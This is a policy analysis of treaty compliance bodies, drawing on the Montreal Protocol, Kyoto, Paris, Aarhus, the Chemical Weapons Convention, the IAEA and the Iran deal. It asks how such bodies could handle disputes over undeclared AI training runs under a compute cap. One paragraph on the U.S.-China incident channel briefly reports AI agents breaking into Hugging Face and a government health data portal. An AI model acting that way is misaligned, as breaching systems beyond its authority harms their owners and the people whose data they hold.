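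The two militaries also have the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers meet to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air but cannot decide who was at fault. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in April 2001, diplomats negotiated the release of the American crew, and in September the officers held a special meeting about safety.

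Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024. Beijing also suspended a military hotline in August 2022, and the two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Both channels were closed during the kind of crisis in which they might have been useful.

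### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials had announced plans for the channel before the leaders met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

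The U.S.-China channel for reporting AI incidents is meant mostly for accidents. In July, agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a way to tell Beijing quickly that it was not an attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either government to report a serious incident involving its models. But public statements did not say who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

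Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thought the channel could remain useful when relations were tense, depending on how well it protected sensitive information. The SCC's history supports his point about protecting information, but the hotline's history does not support his hope that a channel could remain useful in tense periods.

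The November meetings produced modest results. A working group of defence officials on crisis communication first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, UA.News reported. Trump and Xi then talked for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The main AI result was the unwritten understanding that humans must take part in military decisions. Bessent described it more narrowly, as a rule against launching a "major military operation" without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The governments have not defined a major operation or explained how anyone would monitor compliance, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted.

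The understanding therefore has the same gap that the phrase "tested in an ABM mode" had in 1972, but no treaty or commission to fill it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

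Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would give the talks a permanent structure modelled on the maritime agreement. Officials would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing defence channels would handle the physical side of military AI. Godek and Elmgren conclude from past dialogues that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides.

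Neither this proposal nor the channel the leaders agreed on would handle compliance, because no treaty limits what either country may build. Governments would use an incident line to warn each other about failures in their own systems. If B suspected a breach by A, it could use the line to ask about A's training run, but A would have no duty to answer. The shared definitions might be the dialogue's most useful contribution to a later treaty, because A and B would have much less to argue about if American and Chinese engineers had already agreed on what "training" covers.

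### The disputed run behind closed doors

In a commission like the SCC, B's commissioner would write to A's and say that a particular data centre seemed to have used more computing than A declared. B would not need to mention its estimate of 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP or explain how it reached the figure. A would reply that the extra 6 x 10^23 FLOP had gone to synthetic data. The dispute would then resemble the SA-5 case, since A would be admitting the activity but saying that the rule does not cover it.

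A could voluntarily support its account by letting B's engineers read its computing logs, much as the Americans showed photographs of the Montana site. Generating a text takes about a third as much computing as training on it, so the commissioners might then negotiate a rule that exempts data generation up to a third of the computing in the declared run and counts any excess towards the cap.

For a run of 8 x 10^23 FLOP, the exemption would be about 2.7 x 10^23. The remaining 3.3 x 10^23 would bring A's total to 1.13 x 10^24, or 13 percent over the cap. A would presumably hold out for an exemption of half the run's compute, which would put it exactly at the cap of 10^24. B would worry that the larger exemption would let every developer add 5 x 10^23 FLOP of data generation to a run at the full cap. The two could negotiate this difference, but A's interest in clearing itself would shape a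 rule that everyone else had to follow.

The 1978 statement suggests another rule that doesn't depend on a number. Developers could agree not to generate data and train a model on the same cluster at the same time, just as the Soviets and Americans agreed not to test two kinds of equipment together. B could then compare a site's power use on particular dates with what A had declared for those dates.

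The Kamchatka solution would be the easiest for the run that had already finished. A and B would accept the run as it stood and apply the new rule from then on, so A would save face and keep its model. This would not be enough if B thought the model itself was dangerous. B might then ask A to postpone its next run until it had corrected the declaration, as the Soviets held back their submarines in 1976.

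All of this depends on A admitting the extra computing. If A said the chips had been idle or running a weather model, B would face the choice the Americans faced over the 9M729. It could disclose how it had measured the run, which would help A conceal the next one, or withhold the evidence and let A go on denying everything. A could also stop attending, as Russia did.

Negotiators could keep the commission and limit the damage from a deadlock. They could adopt the Phase One deadline, set in days, and send the case automatically to inspectors or a panel if a question is still unresolved by then or either side misses a meeting. That would give B another option short of leaving the treaty. It would also press A to settle in private, because refusing to talk would bring in the outsiders that the commission exists to keep out.

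## The case for committees that help states comply

In nuclear arms control, Washington and Moscow could each assume that the other government knew what was in its own missile silos, but a government may know much less about what a private company is computing on rented chips. Environmental treaties constantly face this problem, because factories and traders cause most of the pollution that governments promise to cut. Many of these treaties therefore have a non-compliance procedure, in which a small committee helps a state meet its obligations. Most of these procedures borrow from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out CFCs and other ozone-destroying chemicals.

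### Inside Montreal's committee

*The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) reports that the United States proposed a compliance procedure late in the Montreal talks and that some Europeans saw it as a ploy to clutter the agenda. The negotiators left the details for later. The parties adopted an interim version in 1990 and a fuller one in 1992, which they revised in 1998.

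The parties elect ten of their number to an Implementation Committee for two-year terms, with a balance between regions. It normally meets twice a year. Under the rules in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), published by the UN office that serves the treaty, a case can start in three ways:

- Another party can write to the secretariat with supporting information. The secretariat forwards the complaint within two weeks, the accused state has three months to reply, and the committee receives the papers within six months of the complaint.
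- The secretariat can raise a possible breach that it notices while preparing its own reports. It asks the state first, and tells the committee if three months pass without an answer or the matter stays unresolved.
- A state can report itself if it concludes that it cannot comply fully despite its "best, bona fide efforts".

The committee then tries to establish what happened and why. It can ask for more information, but it can visit a state only at that state's invitation. The state concerned may join the discussion, but it may not help draft or adopt recommendations on its own case. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty has no such rule for its Council.

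The committee can only recommend. The Meeting of the Parties, where every member state has a seat, makes the decisions, and it usually approves an action plan with dated targets that the committee has discussed with the state. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists only three other options. The parties can provide help, such as money, technology and training, they can issue a caution, and they can suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty, including trade rights and access to funding. Only the parties can interpret the treaty, so the committee could not have settled what the word "training" means.

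Much of the committee's early work was chasing missing statistics. In 1993 it invited nine states to explain in person why they had persistently failed to report their baseline figures. Six came, and five states supplied the figures at the meeting or shortly before it. Mauritania sent its data almost at once when the parties threatened to cut off its funding. Victor concluded that questions and embarrassment worked where compliance was fairly easy, but that harder cases also required money or a threat. Reporting was still poor overall in 1995, when about half the parties had not yet submitted their 1993 data.

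The committee still does this kind of work. In 2025 Armenia asked to revise its baseline for HFCs, a newer group of coolants, and the committee found its evidence insufficient, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*.

### Russia reports itself

The committee's first difficult case began in May 1995, when Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine warned that they might not meet their deadline of 1 January 1996 for ending the use of CFCs and several other chemicals. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty in 1988 as an industrialised country, with the full duties of one. Russia ratified a stricter amendment within a month of the Soviet Union's dissolution, while its economy was collapsing. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, calls the assumption that Russia could meet this standard a "facade". As an industrialised state,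 Russia could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of complying.

The five countries had wanted the Meeting of the Parties to give them a five-year grace period. The committee instead treated their statement as a set of self-reports and examined each country separately. It told Belarus, Russia and Ukraine to write plans for reaching compliance, and found all three first drafts inadequate. It had leverage because the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, would not approve more money for the three until the committee and the parties had broadly endorsed their plans.

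In December 1995 the parties set terms for Russia, recorded in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*. Russia had to report on its progress every year, and aid payments would depend on its settling any questions with the committee. It could keep supplying former Soviet neighbours if it made sure they did not re-export the chemicals. Russia objected strongly to the trade limits and dissented, but the parties adopted the decision "by consensus" anyway.

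Russia's CFC consumption, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys, fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. That was still a breach, since the limit was zero apart from a few exempted uses. In 1998 the parties recorded a new timetable in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, under which Russia would use no more than 6,280 tonnes in 1999 and stop completely by June 2000. As long as Russia kept to the timetable, the parties would treat it as a member in good standing and continue the aid. If it didn't, they would consider suspending its rights.

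Russia missed its targets for both 1999 and 2000. In 2002 the parties noted this, imposed no penalty, and commended Russia because its 2001 data confirmed that it had finished its phase-out, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35*. Russia finished about five years late, roughly the delay it had originally requested, but it had to accept annual reports and export limits in return.

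The aid was cheap for what it achieved. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) gives the final size of the main grant as $52.4 million. A parallel scheme of about $27 million, partly paid from the same grant, closed Russia's seven CFC producers. Counting the overlap once, the total was a little over $70 million. The seven producers had held almost half of the world's CFC production capacity, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*.

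The committee's contribution to this result is harder to judge. Russia's consumption of the main controlled chemicals fell from 48,929 tonnes in 1992 to about 14,000 in 1996, and the grant only took effect in September 1996, so the economic collapse had caused most of the fall before the money arrived. The closure of the factories is better evidence for the procedure. Their output doubled from 14,196 tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000, just before they closed, and the World Bank thought that users would be slow to switch while cheap supplies lasted. The Bank rated the project's outcome satisfactory and the Russian government's performance unsatisfactory.

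Victor mentions another weakness. Many observers privately doubted Russia's figures, and nobody had an independent way of checking them.

### The CFC-11 mystery

Two decades later, scientists detected a breach by measuring the air. Every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Its concentration in the atmosphere should then have fallen faster each year, but by 2013 the decline had slowed.

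Two networks with a total of 13 remote stations measure CFC-11. Because scientists know roughly how long the gas survives in the atmosphere, they can calculate global emissions from the yearly change in its concentration. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American oceans and atmosphere agency, announced that emissions in 2014–2016 had been 25 percent above the average for 2002–2012, as NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* recounts.

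To find the source, researchers used two stations in eastern Asia that detect plumes of polluted air, and traced each plume back to its origin using wind records. They attributed at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This did not prove that anyone was making CFC-11, since old foam and refrigeration equipment leak it too. But emissions of two related chemicals, its raw material and one usually produced alongside it, rose and fell in the same region over the same years. This suggested that new factories were making CFC-11, or at least that old ones were running again.

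The parties handled this differently from Russia's case. No government is known to have lodged a formal complaint against China. Instead, the parties asked their expert panels to investigate at their 2018 meeting, and China carried out inspections and announced stricter enforcement. The inspectors found much less illegal production than the air measurements implied, according to Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021). Emissions nevertheless dropped quickly, as the estimates in NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) show.

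| Period | Global emissions of CFC-11 (thousand tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the rise | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014 to 2017 or 2018, at the peak | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The drop came before the pandemic, so lockdowns do not explain it. Montzka and colleagues think the most likely cause is tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere. If the drop lasts, the extra damage to the ozone layer should be small. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, called the episode the first known substantive violation of the treaty and reported that efforts to deal with it were working.

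The CFC-11 case is good evidence for the treaty as a whole but weaker evidence for its committee, because independent measurements exposed the problem, publicity embarrassed China, and its government wanted to stop the factories and had the power to do so. About five years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and the announcement. Nobody located the rest of the source, because the monitoring stations do not cover enough of the world. Unreported production had left an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in foam and equipment, where it will go on leaking for years. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* describes a puzzle that measurements have since revealed in emissions of one of the chemicals that replaced CFC-11 in foam.

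### Kyoto, Paris and Aarhus

Later treaties changed the Montreal design in different ways. The Kyoto Protocol, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries in 2008–2012, split its committee into two branches of ten people each. The facilitative branch gave advice, and the enforcement branch could rule that a country had exceeded its limit. For every tonne over, the country would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period. It would also have to write a compliance plan and could no longer sell emission allowances to other countries.

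The advisory branch of the Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee achieved very little. In 2006 South Africa complained on behalf of the developing countries that 15 industrialised ones had missed a reporting deadline, and the branch could not gather enough votes to act on most of the complaints. The enforcement branch did better on narrow questions. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because of flaws in its system for estimating emissions, and it lifted the suspension later that year after Greece had fixed them. Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine later went through a similar process. All four countries wanted to trade, so the threat of suspension gave them a reason to comply.

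The 1.3 penalty failed in the case that mattered most, which was Canada's. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they were far above it. In December 2011 it gave notice that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Its environment minister said that buying enough allowances to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the enforcement branch could have ruled on Canada's emissions. Japan and Russia stayed in but accepted no emissions limit for the second period, so they would have had no allowances from which to subtract a penalty.

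The 2015 Paris Agreement has a twelve-member compliance committee that must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Without a state's consent, it can open a case only over a specific omission, such as a missing climate plan or report. It needs consent to examine serious inconsistencies in a report, and it cannot consider whether a target is ambitious enough or whether the state met it. The most it can do is state publicly that a document is missing and recommend an action plan. Its work up to 2026 has therefore dealt with missing and late documents, such as the first full progress reports, which many governments failed to submit by the end-2024 deadline. Even with this mild procedure, the United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

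The Aarhus Convention of 1998, which mostly binds European and Central Asian states, gives people the right to get environmental information, have a say in decisions and go to court. Its compliance committee has nine members, who do not represent their governments, and anyone can send it a complaint. People and organisations have sent about 200. Governments, which are usually more reluctant to accuse another state, have complained about each other only a handful of times.

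Some of those complaints led to changes in national law. In 2010 the committee found that environmental lawsuits in Britain were too expensive. In 2013 the government capped what a losing claimant in England and Wales would normally have to pay towards the other side's costs, at 5,000 pounds for an individual and 10,000 for an organisation. The European Union was less cooperative. In 2017 it would not let the parties endorse a finding against it, although it amended the rule in question four years later. In 2021 Belarus dissolved Ecohome, an anti-nuclear group that had brought complaints to the committee. The parties suspended Belarus's rights under the convention, and Belarus left in 2022.

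### Why AI might need such a committee

The best argument for a committee is that many breaches of an AI treaty would start inside companies. A developer could spread one project over several cloud providers in more than one country, and each provider would see only its own part. The national regulator would probably be new and short of engineers. If a company under-reported its computing use, the government would pass the wrong number on to the treaty body in good faith. A court would still hold the state responsible, and an executive council might treat the false declaration as evidence of cheating. A committee would first ask how the error happened.

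The Russian route might also bring breaches to light earlier. Suppose A's regulator discovers an unlawful training run that no foreign government has noticed. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, reporting the run would give other states evidence that could justify an attack on the hardware, so A's government would have a strong reason to keep quiet. If the same report led to a correction plan and continued access to the treaty's benefits, A would have a reason to disclose the run before B discovered it.

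Self-reporting needs conditions, or companies would finish their training runs before reporting them. A state might have 14 days from discovering a breach to report it, and could not use this route once another party had complained. The protection for states that report would cover a company's conduct but not a government's own projects, and it would lapse if the state missed a step in its compliance plan.

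An AI treaty would also need to adapt the Montreal Protocol's confidentiality rules. The Protocol's implementation committee must protect information it receives in confidence, and its public reports omit that information. However, any party may request the information behind a recommendation if it keeps it confidential. Under an AI treaty, that rule would let one country's government read the training details of another country's leading AI company. A narrower rule could give other parties the committee's totals and keep the logs with the secretariat.

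The public should be able to start a case as well. Ecohome's members knew more about nuclear planning in Belarus than any foreign ministry, and engineers at an AI company would know about a hidden training run long before satellites detected it. Rules like Aarhus's would let them write to the committee directly. The Belarus case also shows that such people would need protection from their own government, such as the asylum that Scher and colleagues' draft offers whistleblowers.

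Negotiators would have to settle the committee's powers at the same time as the limits. Victor found that Montreal's strict targets had helped keep its committee weak, since states that doubted they could comply did not want a strong body watching them. He suggested that compliance rules and commitments should form a single package. Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that many proposals for AI treaties neglect such design questions. They favour a broad framework convention with specific duties where states already agree. Reporting on chips could be one of those duties, and the committee could start work on it years before states agreed on a cap. Montreal's committee spent five years on routine work before the Russian case arrived, and Victor thinks the experience and standing it gained made the case easier to handle.

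### What the ozone treaty had and AI lacks

Montreal worked under unusually good conditions, and AI shares only some of them.

| Condition | Ozone chemicals | Advanced AI chips | Large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Industry developed replacements for most uses | None of similar performance, but a treaty could license chips without banning them | None, because a cap forbids the thing developers want |
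| Funding | Paid for new equipment and closed factories | Could pay for registries and customs staff | Could pay for regulators, but hardly for the profits a developer gives up |
| Few producers | Seven Russian plants had nearly half of world capacity | Very few companies can make them | Dozens of companies can exceed 10^24 FLOP |
| Slow harm | Ozone loss builds up over decades | Usually some time passes between a sale and a forbidden run | Anyone who obtains a finished model can copy and use it at once |
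| Independent evidence | Stations detect the gas in the open air | Sales and shipping records | Power use, and logs that stay inside the data centre |

Advanced chips best fit the Montreal Protocol's approach. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Governments could therefore deny supplies to a state that stayed outside the treaty, much as Montreal restricted trade with non-members. Victor credits the threat of those restrictions, together with the Multilateral Fund, for much of Montreal's membership among developing countries. Chips also pass through customs, and an importer's records should match the exporter's. Smuggling would still be a problem, as it was with CFCs.

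The comparison between AI training runs and the Montreal Protocol holds only for the part of the funding that would go to regulators. The most serious difference is how quickly the harm could happen. The ozone layer could withstand Russia's five-year delay and several years of illegal CFC-11 production in China. If the parties had discovered that production a year later, there would have been somewhat more chlorine in the stratosphere. A ruling on a dangerous AI model might be pointless if it came a year late.

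AI has nothing like the air measurements, and that matters nearly as much. The committee could be patient with China because scientists could check from Hawaii and elsewhere whether emissions were falling. Without that check, it would have had only China's word and inspections that had found very little. An AI committee would be in that position with every plan it approved, unless the treaty also gave it chip records and metering data that did not come from the state in question.

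### Duties that suit a committee

Reporting is the obvious duty for such a committee to handle. Whether a state has filed its list of data centres is a yes-or-no question, late filing seldom causes a catastrophe, and a state with few officials can use the help. The committee could publish a list of missing declarations every quarter and invite the states with the worst records to explain themselves, as the Montreal Protocol's committee did in 1993.

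Licensing suits a compliance committee nearly as well. Since 1997, an amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required parties to license imports and exports of the chemicals it controls, and the protocol's committee follows up on states that have not set up a licensing system. An AI treaty could require licences for selling large numbers of chips and for renting out large clusters. If a country's licences covered 40,000 imported chips but its suppliers had reported shipping 55,000, the committee would ask about the other 15,000. The cause might be a customs error, a smuggling ring or a secret government purchase, and only the last would need a tougher body.

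Incident notification especially needs a lenient procedure. A government often learns about an accident from the company that caused it, after days of internal argument. If the treaty punished late notices, companies and ministries would be tempted not to send them at all. A committee could instead ask why a notice took three weeks and recommend a national rule requiring companies to report accidents within 48 hours.

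A committee of this kind is poorly suited to handling breaches of the cap itself. It could reasonably handle a first breach by a private company that the state had reported itself. It should not be the only body that handles suspicions that a government is hiding a training run, because it can enter a country only by invitation and its timetable is too slow for urgent cases.

### When A's regulator misses a run

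Suppose A's developer used 8 x 10^23 FLOP to train its model on its own cluster and another 6 x 10^23 to generate the synthetic data on rented chips at a second site. It reported only the first figure to the regulator, which passed it on. Six weeks later, the cloud company's quarterly return showed the second job.

If A reports this itself, the committee first has to test A's claim that it did not know. It can compare the developer's licence application with the cloud company's return and with the date A's regulator first asked questions. A government that fined the developer the same week is more believable than one that waited until B complained. The committee can record A's total as 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP, note the disagreement over whether data generation counts as training, and leave that question to the parties.

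A's action plan might then include the following steps:

- A files a corrected declaration within a week, with the logs from both sites.
- Cloud companies in A report every job above 10^22 FLOP to the regulator within days, and no longer quarterly.
- The developer may not release the model or start another large run until the regulator has checked its accounts.
- Engineers from other parties' AI safety institutes help A's regulator to match power use against declared jobs.
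- A reports to the committee every month for a year, and loses access to imported chips if it misses two reports.

The third step deals with what the breach has already produced. The ozone treaty could never recover the CFC-11 already in foam, which will leak whatever China does now. A's model will also still exist after the plan is complete, but it can at least be kept locked up while experts test it, if A really controls the company.

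A penalty like Kyoto's would deduct 1.3 times the excess from the cap on the developer's next run. On B's reading, the run exceeded the cap by 4 x 10^23 FLOP, so the deduction would be 5.2 x 10^23 and the next run could use no more than 4.8 x 10^23. This would hurt the company, which is useful as a deterrent, but it would not make anyone safer from the first model. A smaller second model does not cancel out a larger first one, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide saved later roughly makes up for a tonne emitted now. A's other companies could also still train up to the full cap.

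If state A says nothing and state B has to complain, the Montreal Protocol's timetable is far too slow. The papers could take six months to reach the committee, which might not meet for another six, and the parties would still have to wait for their annual meeting. An AI treaty would need deadlines measured in days and a committee that can meet online at short notice and recommend an immediate pause.

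The treaty should also specify when repeated breaches call for more than help. The Montreal Protocol's parties decided in 1998 that a "persistent pattern of non-compliance" calls for a special report and recommendations (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision X/10*), but they did not say how many breaches make a pattern. For large training runs, two would be enough. If the same developer hid another run after A had promised to monitor the company, A would be either unable or unwilling to control it, and B would be entitled to ask for inspectors.

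## The case for a council of governments backed by inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory. Inspectors from the technical secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) report the facts, and an Executive Council of 41 governments, elected by the members, decides whether those facts amount to a breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides the work in much the same way for nuclear material, and the AI treaty drafts that include an Executive Council copied this arrangement.

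### From a question to an inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, which it must provide within 10 days. The government with doubts can also ask through the Executive Council, which must forward the question and the answer within 24 hours of receiving each. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can have the Director-General assemble experts to examine the data and write a factual report. If the doubt is still unresolved after 60 days, the government that raised it can request a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a seat.

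A challenge inspection is much quicker. The accuser sends the Council and the Director-General a request that identifies the site and gives the information behind its suspicion. The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it. The accused government learns of the request at least 12 hours before the team lands and has no right to refuse the inspection.

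The accused state can slow the inspectors down. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the state and the inspectors first negotiate a boundary around the site. If they still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the boundary the state proposed, that boundary becomes final. The state can also remove papers and equipment that would reveal unrelated secrets. The inspectors' report must describe how far the state cooperated as well as what they found.

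The Council then reviews the report. Its substantive decisions need the votes of two thirds of all members, or 28, so 14 governments can prevent a finding by voting against it or abstaining (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The Council can ask a state to correct a breach by a certain date. If the state does nothing, the Conference can suspend some of its rights or recommend collective measures. Either body can take a grave case to the UN General Assembly or the Security Council, but neither can authorise force.

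### Why nobody has asked for one

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. Trapp, who worked for the OPCW for 13 years, thinks that governments feared the political risks and that a botched inspection could have damaged the procedure itself.

Greengarden lists more specific fears. An accuser has to explain its suspicion, which may expose its sources. In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agents but never asked for an inspection, and the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker suggested that it may not have wanted to disclose its intelligence. The accused might also demand a search in return, or refuse to let inspectors in. A search that found nothing would seem to clear the accused, even if it had moved the weapons the week before.

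Greengarden thinks these problems are manageable. Several governments could make the request together, and they could ask again if the first search failed, because the treaty sets no limit on requests. He also expects the Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous, but this is doubtful. Blocking any request takes 31 votes, and that high threshold protects retaliatory requests as well as genuine ones.

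In April 2018, after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites, and 76 of the missiles hit a research centre at Barzah. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017 under a separate Council decision and had seen nothing that broke the treaty, but Syria had five weeks' notice of the first visit and the inspectors did not see every area. Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection, because they evidently knew which buildings worried them. They trusted their own intelligence more than a search that Syria might obstruct, and a government that suspected a secret training run might reason the same way.

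### Syria and the right to name the culprit

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and under threat of American strikes. The United States and Russia agreed on the terms, the convention's Executive Council turned them into a detailed programme, and a joint mission with the UN eliminated the declared stockpile in about a year. The Council also told inspectors to visit any other site a member named, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter, but no member used that power.

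By 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks. The Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission with Syria's consent. It could establish whether an attack had taken place but had no mandate to name the attacker (International Peace Institute, 2017). The governments on the Council had not negotiated the mission's terms of reference. Trapp writes that the mission therefore depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and that this exposed it to accusations of bias.

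The UN Security Council created a separate body in 2015 to name those responsible. After the body began blaming Syrian forces, Russia vetoed its renewal. In The Hague, Iran and Russia proposed a decision questioning the investigators' work, while the United States and three other governments proposed one holding Syria responsible. The Executive Council adopted neither.

After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain and its allies bypassed the Council by obtaining a special session of the Conference. That June, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Some members have argued that this changed the treaty without a proper amendment.

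The new team reported in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once around Al-Lataminah in March 2017. In July the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, disclose its remaining stocks and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the Conference suspended its rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. It was the first such penalty in the treaty's history.

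The suspension did not persuade Bashar al-Assad to comply, whose government fell to a rebel offensive in December 2024. The new authorities opened sites and records to the inspectors, who announced in May 2026 that they had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW believes there may be another 100, AP (2026) reported. The discovery confirmed what the inspectors had said for years, that the declaration was incomplete.

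On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, notes that 19 of the 26 issues the secretariat had raised were still unresolved ten days earlier, so Syria had not met the condition set in 2021. In November 2025 the Conference had already authorised the Council to decide on the basis of progress, while stating that its decision "does not create any precedent for the future" (OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025)). Abdulghany, who writes for a Syrian human rights group, stresses that Syria's other duties remain and that the decision does not affect anyone's criminal responsibility.

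The members could relax the condition to reward a cooperative new government because they had set it themselves, whereas a court could hardly have relaxed its own condition for that reason.

### How the nuclear agency's Board finds a breach

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under Article XII.C of its Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to a Board of 35 governments. The Board calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board decides by a simple majority, not counting abstentions.

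The Agency can also request a special inspection in its own name, which spares governments from making the accusation. In February 1993 it asked to see two sites in North Korea. After North Korea refused, the Agency showed the Board satellite photographs supplied by the United States. In March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance. The process took less than two months, but North Korea kept its programme and tested a bomb in 2006.

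The Board has voted on Iran many times since an exile group revealed a hidden enrichment plant in 2002.

| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Had the case reported to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2022 | Urged Iran to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites | 30 | 2 | 3 |
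| June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance again | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demanded an account of Iran's enriched uranium and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |

Neither finding of non-compliance would have passed under the OPCW's rule, which on a board of 35 would require 24 votes.

The first finding came three years after the revelation, largely because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and wanted to keep the threat of referring it to the Security Council. The finding on 12 June 2025 concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The resolution delayed a referral to give diplomacy another chance. Israel attacked the next day. It had been preparing for months, so the vote did not cause the attack, but Iran accused the Agency of paving the way for it and suspended cooperation within weeks. The inspectors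 could then no longer monitor the uranium that had worried the Board most.

### The Iran deal's clock

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief. The other participants were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Any participant that thought another was breaking the deal could start a timed procedure:

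- A Joint Commission of all the participants had 15 days to resolve the complaint.
- Foreign ministers then had another 15 days. Alongside or instead of them, an advisory board could give a non-binding opinion in the same time. It had three members, one from each side of the dispute and one independent.
- The Joint Commission had up to 5 days to consider the board's opinion.
- If the complainant was still dissatisfied and regarded the breach as significant, it could stop honouring its own commitments or notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to act.

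The sequence took at most 65 days unless the participants agreed to extend a stage. In the last step, the Security Council had to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, and the old UN sanctions returned if it adopted none within 30 days. Britain or France could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and Russia could not use its veto to stop them.

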